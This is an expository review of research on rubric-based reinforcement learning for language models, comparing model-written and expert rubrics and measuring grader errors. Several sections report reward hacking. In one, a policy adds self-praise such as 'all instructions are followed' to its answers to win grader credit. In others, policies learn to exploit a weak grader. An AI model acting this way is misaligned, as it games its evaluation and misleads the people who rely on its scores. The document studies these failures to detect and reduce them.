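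After training, the share of answers meeting every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. The largest gain, from 42.4% to 51.5%, was on following system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The score on MultiChallenge, another benchmark of long conversations, rose from 37.4% to 40.3%, and the IFEval score hardly changed from 89.9%.

### All or nothing

RIFL's reward is 1 if an answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, which is closer to RLCF's definition of an acceptable answer than RLCF's own weighted average is. An answer can't make up for failing some criteria by meeting others, as the evasive bicarbonate answer did when it beat the terse one, but the terse answer would also score 0. This is harsh for medical advice but reasonable when the user has asked for each item.

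He et al. compared this all-or-nothing reward with one that gives credit for the fraction of criteria met. Training with the all-or-nothing reward gave a score of 58.1% on AdvancedIF, and training with the fractional one gave 53.6%. The reported score for a mixture of the two is 55.7%, but its three category scores average 52.8%, so its rank is uncertain. AdvancedIF also counts only answers that meet every criterion, which favours a policy trained with the all-or-nothing reward.

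The researchers suggest that fractional rewards may be noisier because the grader misjudges individual criteria. This isn't very convincing, because a single wrong "no" lowers an all-or-nothing reward from 1 to 0, but lowers a fractional reward by only one criterion's share.

Partial credit can also increase the number of answers that meet every criterion. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training Qwen3-4B with a partial-credit reward on the benchmark's single-turn prompts and their expert criteria. On 81 held-out prompts, the number of answers meeting every criterion rose from 21 to 30, while the average answer became a third shorter. The sample is small, and there was no all-or-nothing run for comparison. Still, the shorter answers show that a policy can meet more criteria without writing more. Criteria drawn from instructions often limit length or rule things out, unlike those in the bicarbonate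 rubric.

### Answers addressed to the grader

Early in their experiments, He and colleagues noticed that the policy was adding self-praise to its answers, such as "all instructions are followed", apparently because this led the grader to give a high reward.

The paper gives a worse example from a policy trained with an untuned Maverick as grader. A parent had asked for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation marks, among other requirements. The policy wrote the invitation, counted the exclamation marks in its answer, and then rewrote the whole thing repeatedly until the output broke off. Some of this may have been a clumsy attempt to get the count right rather than to mislead the grader, but the result was unusable as an invitation.

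The problem seems to come from both the grader and the rubric. The grader accepts an answer's claims about itself, and a checklist made only of the user's requirements has no item against self-commentary. So besides training the grader, He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean answer without odd artifacts such as wordy self-evaluation, and the other requires the last sentence to be complete.

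Under an all-or-nothing reward, an answer that fails any added criterion gets no reward. With partial credit, it might make up for that failure if its boasting misled the grader on other items.

The paper gives only qualitative evidence for its claim that these criteria "fully address this issue". It reports no count of such artifacts with and without the criteria, and no benchmark score for a policy trained without them. In its printed example, a teacher asks for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained without the added criteria followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, printed the full set three times and began a fourth. The policy trained with them wrote five jokes and stopped.

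The cleaner answers still break some of the stated rules. The teacher asked for fruit or vegetables in about half of the jokes, but all five include them. The dragon invitation written under the trained grader contains ten exclamation marks, and the limit was five. A short program like those RLCF uses would have caught the extra exclamation marks, but RIFL uses a language model for all its checking.

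### What the user doesn't say

The expert's seven criteria for the Ozarks request don't include whether the trails exist or the walking times are right. An answer with invented trails could meet all seven criteria if it followed the format and replaced the two trails the user wanted swapped out. The user didn't ask for real trails because nobody would think to, but invented ones are useless for planning a weekend, and a wrong walking time could leave the user hiking after dark.

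This gap exists partly because, when building the benchmark, He and colleagues avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions and prompts that also test other abilities, such as factual accuracy. That makes instruction following easier to measure by itself, but it also removes many of the cases in which a checklist of stated requirements would fail.

Accuracy is easy to add to a checklist, but humour, which the kindergarten jokes lack, is harder. In one joke, the question is what has three apples and is happy, and the answer is "A trio of tasty treats, isn't that just 3 to be happy about?" The teacher specified the numbers, the question-and-answer format and the vegetables, but didn't say that five-year-olds should laugh. A rubric writer could add an item about humour, but the grader would have to guess what children find funny because the request contains nothing to check against.

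Sometimes a checklist misses a requirement because the user never wrote it down. *AURA* (2026) tests agents in simulated scenes, where a question such as "where is X?" can be a way of asking whether X is available. An obvious checklist for that question would only check that the answer gives the location. A model grader scored how well agents covered the underlying need. Agents that answered such questions literally averaged 0.223 out of 1, while agents that tried to infer the need averaged 0.804. The questions were designed to hide that need, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary use.

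Flawed sample answers could reveal some unstated requirements to a rubric writer, who might notice, for example, that a weak model has invented a trail. But noticing this takes the same judgement that language models often lack when they act on requests themselves. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simple-looking requests with unstated constraints, such as a need for privacy or accessibility. The best model handled 48.3% of them correctly, even though it could explore a simulated environment for clues, whereas a model that extracts a checklist from a request has only the request's text.

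## What model-written rubrics omit when compared with expert ones

People who write a checklist from a request also have only its text, but they often notice what the user left unsaid. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets that record which answer people preferred. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote a rubric without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their versions, keeping only the criteria both annotators agreed on. Each rubric has 2 to 10 yes-or-no items, usually 4 to 6.

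About 60% of the pairs come from general chat and coding, and another 24% from science and mathematics. The nine annotators were practitioners in the relevant fields and doctoral students, with experience evaluating language models. "Expert" therefore means something different here than in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria.

### Judging the same pairs with and without a rubric

In each test, a language model picks the better of two answers. It does this with no rubric, with a rubric it writes itself from the instruction, and with the annotators' rubric. The figures are the percentages of pairs on which the model chose the answer that people preferred.

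| Model | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human rubric | Gain from human over self-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

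(The paper prints a gain of 27.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, but its two scores differ by 28.3.)

Every model scored higher when it wrote its own rubric than with no rubric, but five of the seven gained less than 5 points. Replacing the model's rubric with the annotators' rubric added another 22 to 28 points. This gap was not clearly smaller for stronger models, although it was smallest for Gemini-3-Pro, which scored best with its own rubrics.

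A check with human judges supports the view that the rubrics cause the errors. Two people judged 100 random pairs and were right 92% of the time with the annotators' rubrics but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs. The two people did almost as badly as Gemini when they had to follow its rubrics, though it would help to know how well they did with no rubric.

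### What the annotators included and the models left out

One user asked for Java code to convert queries written in SQL, a common database language, into queries for a different kind of database. The user also asked for the code to "handle all the cases". The annotators considered handling every case unrealistic. Their rubric requires an answer to say so, define which queries it supports and excludes, and provide working code for the supported ones. The model-written rubric requires the code to handle all the cases. It also specifies a particular software library and programming pattern, neither of which the user mentioned.

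The first of the two answers is a partial converter that claims to handle everything. The second explains that handling everything isn't feasible and proposes a limited version. The annotators' rubric favours the second answer, while the model's rubric favours the first because the second, though honest, isn't "complete".

In the other main example, a user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The answer depends on the interest rate, which the user doesn't give. Over 30 years, a lump sum of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 at 3% a year and about 519,000 at 5%. The annotators' rubric requires an answer to point out what is missing, avoid calculating from guessed figures, and ask the user for the rate. The model's rubric checks whether the calculation is correct, so an answer that asks for the rate fails and one that assumes 3% passes.

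If this rubric were used as the training reward, GRPO would make the model more likely to guess and less likely to ask. The grader would still be applying the rubric correctly, because the arithmetic in the preferred answer is right.

The annotators' rubric is open to question too. Many users would probably prefer an answer that calculates the total using a 3% rate, says that the rate is an assumption and asks for the real one. That answer would fail the rubric's item against guessed figures.

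Adding a general criterion about asking for missing facts is not enough either. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of errors in medical answers, tested a criterion that penalises a failure to seek information. Using it, the grader, GPT-4.1, flagged the same share of answers with that error inserted as of original answers. Only six answers had the error inserted, but GPT-4.1 also flagged many original answers, in some cases after reasoning that nothing was missing. The annotators' version is easier to apply because it names the missing interest rate.

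Some requirements depend on the audience. Zhang and colleagues note that explaining blockchain to grandparents calls for plain language, and that a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes. They argue that models struggle to infer such requirements. But they don't count how often the models missed criteria about audience, feasibility or missing facts, so the list of typical omissions rests on a few printed examples.

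### When the right answer is a refusal

RubricBench gives numbers for one kind of omission because it reports accuracy on safety prompts separately. Given pairs of answers to these prompts, models chose the preferred answer 25% to 39% of the time with rubrics they wrote themselves and 88.8% to 95.0% of the time with human rubrics. Guessing would give 50%. Safety makes up only 7% of the benchmark, or about 80 pairs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

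One safety prompt is a request for a graphic description of a real singer's headless body. The annotators' rubric requires a short, respectful refusal. The model's rubric requires sensory detail and every event in the requested story, so a refusal fails and the graphic answer passes. The checklists in RLCF had the same problem with harmful requests.

The self-written rubrics didn't create this problem, since GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored about 33% on the safety pairs with no rubric and 31% to 39% with their own. But a rubric that turns compliance into a list of requirements would be a bad reward for a policy that already tends to comply too readily.

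### How many of the human criteria models recover

Zhang and colleagues also compared the annotators' rubrics item by item with model-written rubrics from five published prompting methods. They measured recall, the share of the annotators' criteria that also appear in the model's rubric.

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall of human criteria | Model's criteria with no human match |
|---|---|---|---|
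| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

Even the best method missed nearly half of the annotators' criteria, and it had help, because CheckEval starts from general criteria that people selected.

These figures probably understate how much the rubrics covered, because the matching was strict. Two items matched only if essentially the same answers would satisfy each of them, so a broader item that covered the same concern did not count. A language model did the matching, and it agreed with human judgments on 79% of a sample of 200.

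Sampling more rubrics didn't close the gap with human rubrics. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% as the number of sampled rubrics rose from 4 to 32, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at about 57%. Having the models revise their rubrics changed accuracy by about one point at most. But Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two items drawn at random from a human rubric, and 85.3% with eight. More samples from the same model seem to repeat similar criteria and rarely add the missing ones.

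### How much of the gap the benchmark creates

GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored about 40% with no rubric, below the 50% expected from guessing, because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. They kept a pair if the instruction combined several demands, if the rejected answer looked better on the surface, or if judge models' evaluations of the pair contained at least two kinds of reasoning error. A rejected answer could look better because it was at least one and a half times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident.

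These cases are useful to study because a policy in training is likely to find answers that look better than they are. But the gap of about 26 points is not an average over ordinary prompts, where the better answer often looks better too. Choosing pairs on which judge models reason badly also puts the models, but not the annotators, at a disadvantage.

The instructions for writing rubrics may also widen the gap. The OpenRubric prompt tells the model to check whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives". It mentions implicit constraints, but its examples are answering every sub-question and maintaining context. This does little to elicit items that reward refusing a request or calling it impossible. The annotators' guidelines listed safety among the areas to cover and included requirements implied by the context. Giving models the same guidelines would show how much of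 the gap comes from the prompt, but Zhang and colleagues don't report doing so.

The label "hallucinated" is too harsh for a model's unmatched criteria. Suppose an annotator's rubric has five items and a model's has fifteen. Even if the model includes all five, the other ten have no match, which gives a hallucination rate of 67%. OpenRubric's rate, with about 15 items per rubric, was 72.6%, and much of this figure reflects the length of the lists.

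The paper has better evidence on how useful the extra criteria are. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 732 model-written and 574 human-written criteria from 1 to 5 for how necessary they were to the user's request. It gave the lowest rating, meaning irrelevant or invented, to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones. The average ratings were close, at 3.68 for the models and 3.83 for the humans. The models did write more needless criteria, but far fewer than the hallucination rates of 54% to 76% suggest.

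The accuracy results do not depend on matching, so none of this changes them. An unnecessary item can still do harm if it outweighs the item that should decide the comparison, as the demand for a particular library could in the SQL example. Chen and colleagues report that naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, another set of answer pairs, from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%.

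### Why rubrics with gaps can still train a policy

These results seem to contradict the HealthBench experiment in which a policy trained with rubrics based on reference answers did about as well as one trained with the physicians' rubrics. The obvious difference is that the models in RubricBench had no reference answer, so they had to infer from the question alone that something was missing. Given a good reply to the savings question, one that asked for the interest rate, they could have made asking for the rate a criterion.

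But this can't be the whole explanation, because even rubrics written without reference answers did only slightly worse than the physicians'. The two studies also measure different things. HealthBench adds up credit for many points, so a policy can gain a lot from a rubric that contains only half of them. The verdict on a RubricBench pair often depends on one or two criteria, and a rubric that lacks them can reverse it.

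GRPO only compares answers with each other, so the missing criterion in the savings example also matters only when some answers ask for the rate and others guess. The omission could therefore make a policy that already asks fairly often ask less, but it would not have this effect on a policy that never asks. RubricBench trains no policies, so it doesn't directly support either prediction.

Both findings can be true if model-written rubrics cover enough to raise an average score but are unreliable when the best answer differs from what the user literally asked for. That weakness would have little effect on an average score over ordinary medical questions.

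### When the criteria are in the source documents

Source documents, like reference answers, can give a rubric writer information that the request lacks. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) studied the kind of review of contracts and company records that lawyers do before an acquisition. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the instruction and the source documents and asked for a rubric in a single call. The model recovered about 78% of the criteria in rubrics written by senior practitioners.

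That is far above the 26% to 54% in RubricBench, but the tests differ in several ways. Many of the criteria here concern facts in the documents, such as whether the summary includes a contract's total value of $43.2 million. The model is also newer, and the matching looks more lenient because two criteria only had to state the same requirement to match. GPT-5.6 Sol also did the matching, with no human check, and there were only four test tasks. The result shows that models can find many expert criteria when they have the relevant documents, but it doesn't show how much better newer models are at noticing what a request leaves out.

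In the experiment, as in RubricBench, repeated sampling helped little. Generating more criteria in the same way raised recall by at most 1.5 points. Each different way of searching the documents, such as going through each contractual obligation or following one company's name from document to document, raised recall by 6 to 10 points. All the methods together reached 87.6%.

By then there were 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task. With 16 answers per prompt, checking 400 criteria would take 6,400 decisions, compared with about 120 for the medical rubrics. The list therefore has to be shortened, and the method did this badly. The top 60 criteria in its automatic ranking covered only 34.9% of the practitioners' criteria, although a perfect choice of 60 would have covered the full 87.6%. The method ranks criteria higher when they resemble many others in the pool, so it tends to keep several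 versions of an obvious point and drop a rare but important one.

### Whether different models write the same criteria

Another way to fill the gaps might be to combine rubrics from several models, if the models overlook different things. For a test called GER-Eval, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Qwen2.5 write criteria for chatbot answers, open-ended dialogue, news summaries and biomedical summaries. Each model wrote about five to eight criteria per task, which makes them much more general than rubrics for a single prompt.

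The lists overlap most on broad qualities. For dialogue, GPT-4o and Llama both listed relevance, engagement and coherence. GPT-4o added creativity, depth, politeness and humour, and Llama added fluency and contextual understanding. For biomedical summaries, both listed accuracy, clarity, relevance and completeness, which GPT-4o called coverage. GPT-4o also listed engagement, which is an odd criterion for a summary of a research paper.

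Siro and colleagues then checked what share of each model's distinct criteria matched a human one. Without examples, the five models averaged 91% for dialogue, 87% for chatbot answers, 73% for biomedical summaries and 61% for news summaries. Siro and colleagues report that the share exceeds 80% on most datasets, but these averages exceed it on only two of the four. The figures also can't be compared with the recall figures from RubricBench, because a model could score 100% by listing three obvious criteria and leaving out everything else.

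Models can also write the same criterion but apply it differently. When several models scored dialogue for relevance using Llama's criteria, their agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For biomedical summaries it was 0.03, and no biomedical criterion from either Llama or GPT-4o reached 0.2. Chen and colleagues conclude from this study that rubrics should not be written once and used with every model. That seems right for the biomedical task but too broad for dialogue, where agreement on Llama's criteria ranged from 0.73 to 0.81.

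The biomedical disagreement may have little to do with who wrote the criteria. When the models used human-written criteria for the same task, their scores still correlated with human scores at 0.30 at most. They probably didn't know enough to judge the summaries with any rubric. All five models are older ones, and Siro and colleagues did not test whether pooling the models' criteria would recover more of the human ones.

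### Borrowing criteria from similar questions

A developer with no reference answer for a question may still have expert rubrics for similar questions. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested this situation on HealthBench with Qwen3-14B, a small open model. For each new question, a search program found the 20 most similar questions in a training set, and the model received their physician-written rubrics before writing its own.

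This reduced the share of physicians' criteria that the model missed from 56.4% to 41.2%, and the share of the model's own criteria that matched none of the physicians' from 55.7% to 41.6%. These levels depend heavily on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. Under a looser threshold, the retrieval method missed only 2.4% of the physicians' criteria. The difference between methods is therefore more informative than either method's level.

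Dhole and Agichtein also scored answers with both the generated rubrics and the physicians' own. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426 when the model saw no example rubrics from physicians, 0.466 with 20 random examples and 0.545 with 20 similar ones. About a third of the improvement therefore came from seeing any physicians' rubrics, and the rest from choosing relevant ones. Fine-tuning the model on physicians' rubrics raised the correlation to only 0.457. The fine-tuned model copied the physicians' wording better but matched their meaning less well, judging by a model's similarity ratings.

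In one printed example, retrieval recovers some but not all of the omitted criteria. The user is in labour at a small rural health post without surgery and asks what to do if there are complications. The rubric written without examples covers the need for urgent transfer and some warning signs. The rubric written with retrieval also asks for a transport plan, practical care while waiting and advice that suits a place with few resources.

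The physicians' rubric also rewards specific first-aid advice, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first, and penalises specific dangerous advice, such as pulling hard on the baby's head. Neither generated rubric contains these items. The model learned from similar questions what kinds of things physicians look for, but it still needed the medical knowledge for this case.

The rubric written without examples also has a basic scoring error, which the paper doesn't discuss. All five of its negative items describe good behaviour. One, for example, takes 5 points from an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management" of complications. An answer that meets every item earns 17 points and loses 17, so it scores zero. The retrieval rubric has this error in only one of its five negative items, so a perfect answer gets 47 of 57 points.

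The same error may be common in rubrics written without examples. Physician-written answers scored −0.035 on average under these rubrics, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' own. Showing random examples raised the average to 0.397. Some of the benefit of examples may therefore come from getting the signs right rather than from recovering missed criteria. The further gain from similar examples is harder to explain this way, because random ones had already brought the average close to that of the physicians' rubrics.

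Retrieval also has drawbacks. It increased the share of near-duplicate pairs of criteria from 12.6% to 17.0%, and duplicates give one requirement extra weight. In the labour example, one item rewards urging transfer and another penalises failing to do so. The method also needs a large collection of expert rubrics in the same field, so it extends the use of existing expert work but doesn't replace it.

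### Where the human rubrics fall short

Human rubrics, the standard in this comparison, have faults of their own. The physicians' rubric for the labour question gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in prolonged labour, but takes away 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure in the same situation. An answer with this advice could meet both criteria and lose 3 points overall.

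Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks had their weights backwards, with more points for less essential criteria. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the "expert panel" that decided what was essential consisted of five characters played by GPT-5.5. If models misjudge which requirements matter, as RubricBench suggests, the panel may have been wrong about some of those ten rubrics.

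Even with human-written rubrics, six of the seven models in RubricBench misjudged 15% to 18% of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini misjudged 27%. Some of these errors come from gaps in the rubrics. In one pair about drinking water, both answers met every item, so the judge picked a winner using a criterion that wasn't in the rubric. The two human judges, using the same kind of rubric, also misjudged 8 of their 100 pairs, so better judging might not remove every error.

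Other mistakes came from the judge. One human rubric required complete code that the user could paste straight into a program. The judge noted that one answer lacked this but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

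## Grader errors that training learns to exploit

Overlooking a missing piece of code does more damage when a grader does it during training than when a judge does it in a single comparison, because GRPO makes credited answers more likely whether or not they deserved the credit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, Scale AI, May 2026) measures how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from such errors.

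### A weak grader, a strong grader and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, twice on 12,519 medical prompts and twice on 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written rubrics. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini graded one run and GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, graded the other. All other settings stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini is a realistic weak grader, since Gunjal and colleagues used it to train their policies.

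The reference panel consists of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and its scores never affect the training reward. It grades a sample of the policy's answers with the same rubrics and instructions as the training grader, so any difference between the two scores comes from the graders.

To choose the two training graders, the researchers had several candidates mark the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts per subject. They compared the verdicts with the panel's majority vote. The table gives the share of all verdicts in each category.

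| Grader | Wrongly credits: medicine | Wrongly credits: science | Wrongly refuses: medicine | Wrongly refuses: science | Agrees: medicine | Agrees: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% | 82.9% | 75.8% |
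| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

The direction of a grader's errors matters as well as their number, because a policy can learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly credits but gains nothing from a criterion the grader wrongly refuses. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited criteria more than four times as often as it wrongly refused them. GPT-OSS-20B did almost as well as GPT-OSS-120B, which suggests that a good grader doesn't have to be very large, but the researchers didn't train a policy with the smaller model.

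### The exploitation rate

When the training reward rises, the policy may be improving or collecting more undeserved credit, and usually it does some of both. The exploitation rate estimates how much of the new credit is undeserved. Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded the policy's answers to the same 300 test prompts and identified the criteria that the training grader credited now but hadn't credited 25 steps earlier. The rate is the share of these criteria's total weight that belongs to the ones all three panel members rejected.

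Here is an invented example with five of the bicarbonate criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Credited at step 100 | Credited at step 125 | Panel members who reject it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 1.0 | yes | yes | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | no | yes | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | yes | yes | 3 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 0.7 | no | yes | 3 |
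| Mentions the overcorrection risk | 0.9 | no | yes | 2 |

The grader has newly credited three criteria with a total weight of 2.6. The whole panel rejects one of them, the step-by-step calculation, so the exploitation rate is 0.7/2.6, or 27%. If two rejections were enough, the overcorrection item would count too and the rate would be 62%. The explanation of the partial correction is excluded because the grader was already crediting it by mistake at step 100.

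The two graders gave very different results:

| Subject | Grader | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no rising trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, no rising trend |

The starting levels partly reflect ordinary grader error rather than exploitation. Even a policy that never changed would write somewhat different answers at each checkpoint, and an unreliable grader would credit some of the differences by mistake, so part of the 39% comes from GPT-4o-mini's usual error rate. The rise is better evidence that the policy learned to exploit the grader, but it could also come from a slowdown in real improvement. Deserved new credits would then become rarer, and undeserved ones would make up a larger share even if their number stayed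 the same.

The rewards themselves remove most of this doubt. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The training reward kept rising until the end or very near it, so the policy was still earning more credit from the weak grader after it had stopped improving by the panel's standard. Training against that grader still helped, since most of the gain in the panel's reward remained at the end of the run.

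HealthBench checks the policies with physicians' criteria and a different grader, GPT-4.1. On 1,000 of its conversations, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader improved from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% at step 350 and finished at 31.6%. The paper reports that the policy trained with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, lost 25% of its gain, but the paper's table of scores gives 19%. The researchers trained only one policy per setting, so this decline could partly be chance. The final 3.9-point gap between the two policies is more convincing.

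A larger policy didn't solve the problem. The researchers repeated the medical GPT-4o-mini run with the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 as the policy. The larger policies earned higher rewards from the panel, but at all three sizes the exploitation rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. All three models are small by current standards and belong to one older family, so much larger policies may behave differently.

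### Three kinds of undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations and wrote one sentence about why the training grader had gone wrong, leaving out the subject matter. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into types.

One medical criterion in the paper requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which leads to hemodilution (thinner blood). Three invented answers show how a grader could wrongly mark the criterion as met.

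In 36.0% of the cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. Nearly all of these answers included one required element but lacked another. For example, an answer might say that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass but not mention the dilution. A few errors involved lists, such as accepting two examples when the criterion asked for three.

Another answer says only that mild anemia is common in healthy pregnancies. A reader who knows the physiology can work out why, and a lenient grader may give credit for an explanation the answer only implies. This type, which also includes answers that make the required recommendation but omit the required reason, accounted for 34.6%.

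In the remaining 29.4%, the grader gave credit to answers that covered the topic or a related idea but didn't make the claim the criterion required. For example, an answer might mention that pregnancy places heavy demands on the blood and circulation.

The grading instructions already tell the grader to credit a criterion only if the answer meets every part of it, so a firmer instruction would probably not help much. Splitting compound criteria into separate items looks more promising, but it would require more grading decisions and would not fix the other two types, which make up nearly two thirds of the cases. Grading the same criteria one at a time seems to make little difference. On medical answers that experts had labeled, it changed graders' agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points.

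GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions with both graders, and those proportions barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of grading with rubrics rather than one model's blind spots. That may be right, but both graders used the same rubrics, so the proportions could depend on how many criteria are compound or loosely worded. The models that described and sorted the errors may also have influenced the proportions, and the paper reports no human check of the sorting.

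Implied content is the most debatable type of error, because a doctor might reasonably accept an answer that makes a point obvious without stating it. In some of these cases, the panel may have been too strict and the training grader right to give credit.

### A stopping signal that needs no grader

Running three expensive models on every criterion at every checkpoint costs too much for routine use. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, which requires only the policy and the rubrics. At each checkpoint, the policy receives a prompt together with its rubric and writes ten answers. The researchers then calculate how likely the policy would be to write those same answers with and without the rubric in view:

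**gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it**

The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers while it could see the rubric. Suppose the average is −1.3 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, a gap of −0.5. If training raises the first average to −1.0 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.2. The policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write if it could see it.

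This is a useful target because the policy does much better when it sees the criteria. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions, compared with 0.25 without it and at most 0.38 after training with GPT-4o-mini. The untrained model could already meet most of the criteria, and its low score without the rubric came mostly from not knowing what they were.

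In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. It came closest to zero within 100 training steps of the panel reward's peak. With the weak grader, the gap then stalled or widened again, but nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop. Longer answers don't explain this pattern. Answers grew more with the weak grader, so if the gap followed length, it would have kept shrinking in the runs where it stalled.

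Using the gap to decide when to stop training brought a modest benefit. Across the three policy sizes, the checkpoint with the smallest gap scored at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint on the panel's reward, while the one with the highest training reward scored 0.45% to 1.81% below it. A developer can't recognise a peak until the policy has passed it, so using this signal requires keeping earlier checkpoints. The gap also can't reveal faults in the rubric itself, because answers written to the rubric serve as its ideal. The same study found such faults even with the strong grader.

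### Whether the graders agree with experts

The exploitation rate is accurate only if the panel is right when it overrules the training grader. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' judgments with pass/fail labels from medical and science experts, using 100 prompts and about 3,200 labels in each subject.

They report macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" verdicts and one for "not met" verdicts. *ClinConsensus* explains that this gives both verdicts equal weight, so macro-F1 is less sensitive than raw agreement to an imbalance between them. If experts marked 77% of criteria as met, a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

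| Grader | Medicine, macro-F1 | Science, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.763 | 0.745 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.802 | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.797 | 0.794 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.806 | 0.807 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.809 | 0.813 |
| Unanimous panel rejections | 0.805 | 0.803 |

GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so these figures give little reason to assume that the panel is right when the two disagree. Some of the 15% to 28% exploitation in its runs may be ordinary disagreement between graders of similar quality. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger, because it agreed less with the experts in both subjects.

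The paper treats its exploitation rates as a conservative lower bound on what people would find, but experts would have accepted some of the criteria that the panel rejected. Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion is more conservative than a majority vote, yet even the unanimous rejections match the experts' verdicts at only about 0.80.

The answers in this test came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the rubrics came from a different collection. A policy trained against a grader tends to write answers that the grader misjudges. The gap between GPT-4o-mini and the panel looks fairly small on ordinary answers, but that is weak evidence of how large it becomes after hundreds of training steps.

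Mahmoud and colleagues say the panel's scores are in the range of agreement among experts on HealthBench and PRBench. This is true of PRBench, a benchmark of law and finance tasks. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), two experts and several models marked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 of the tasks. The experts agreed with each other at a macro-F1 of 0.813 (kappa 0.589), and the models agreed with the experts at a macro-F1 of 0.765 to 0.802.

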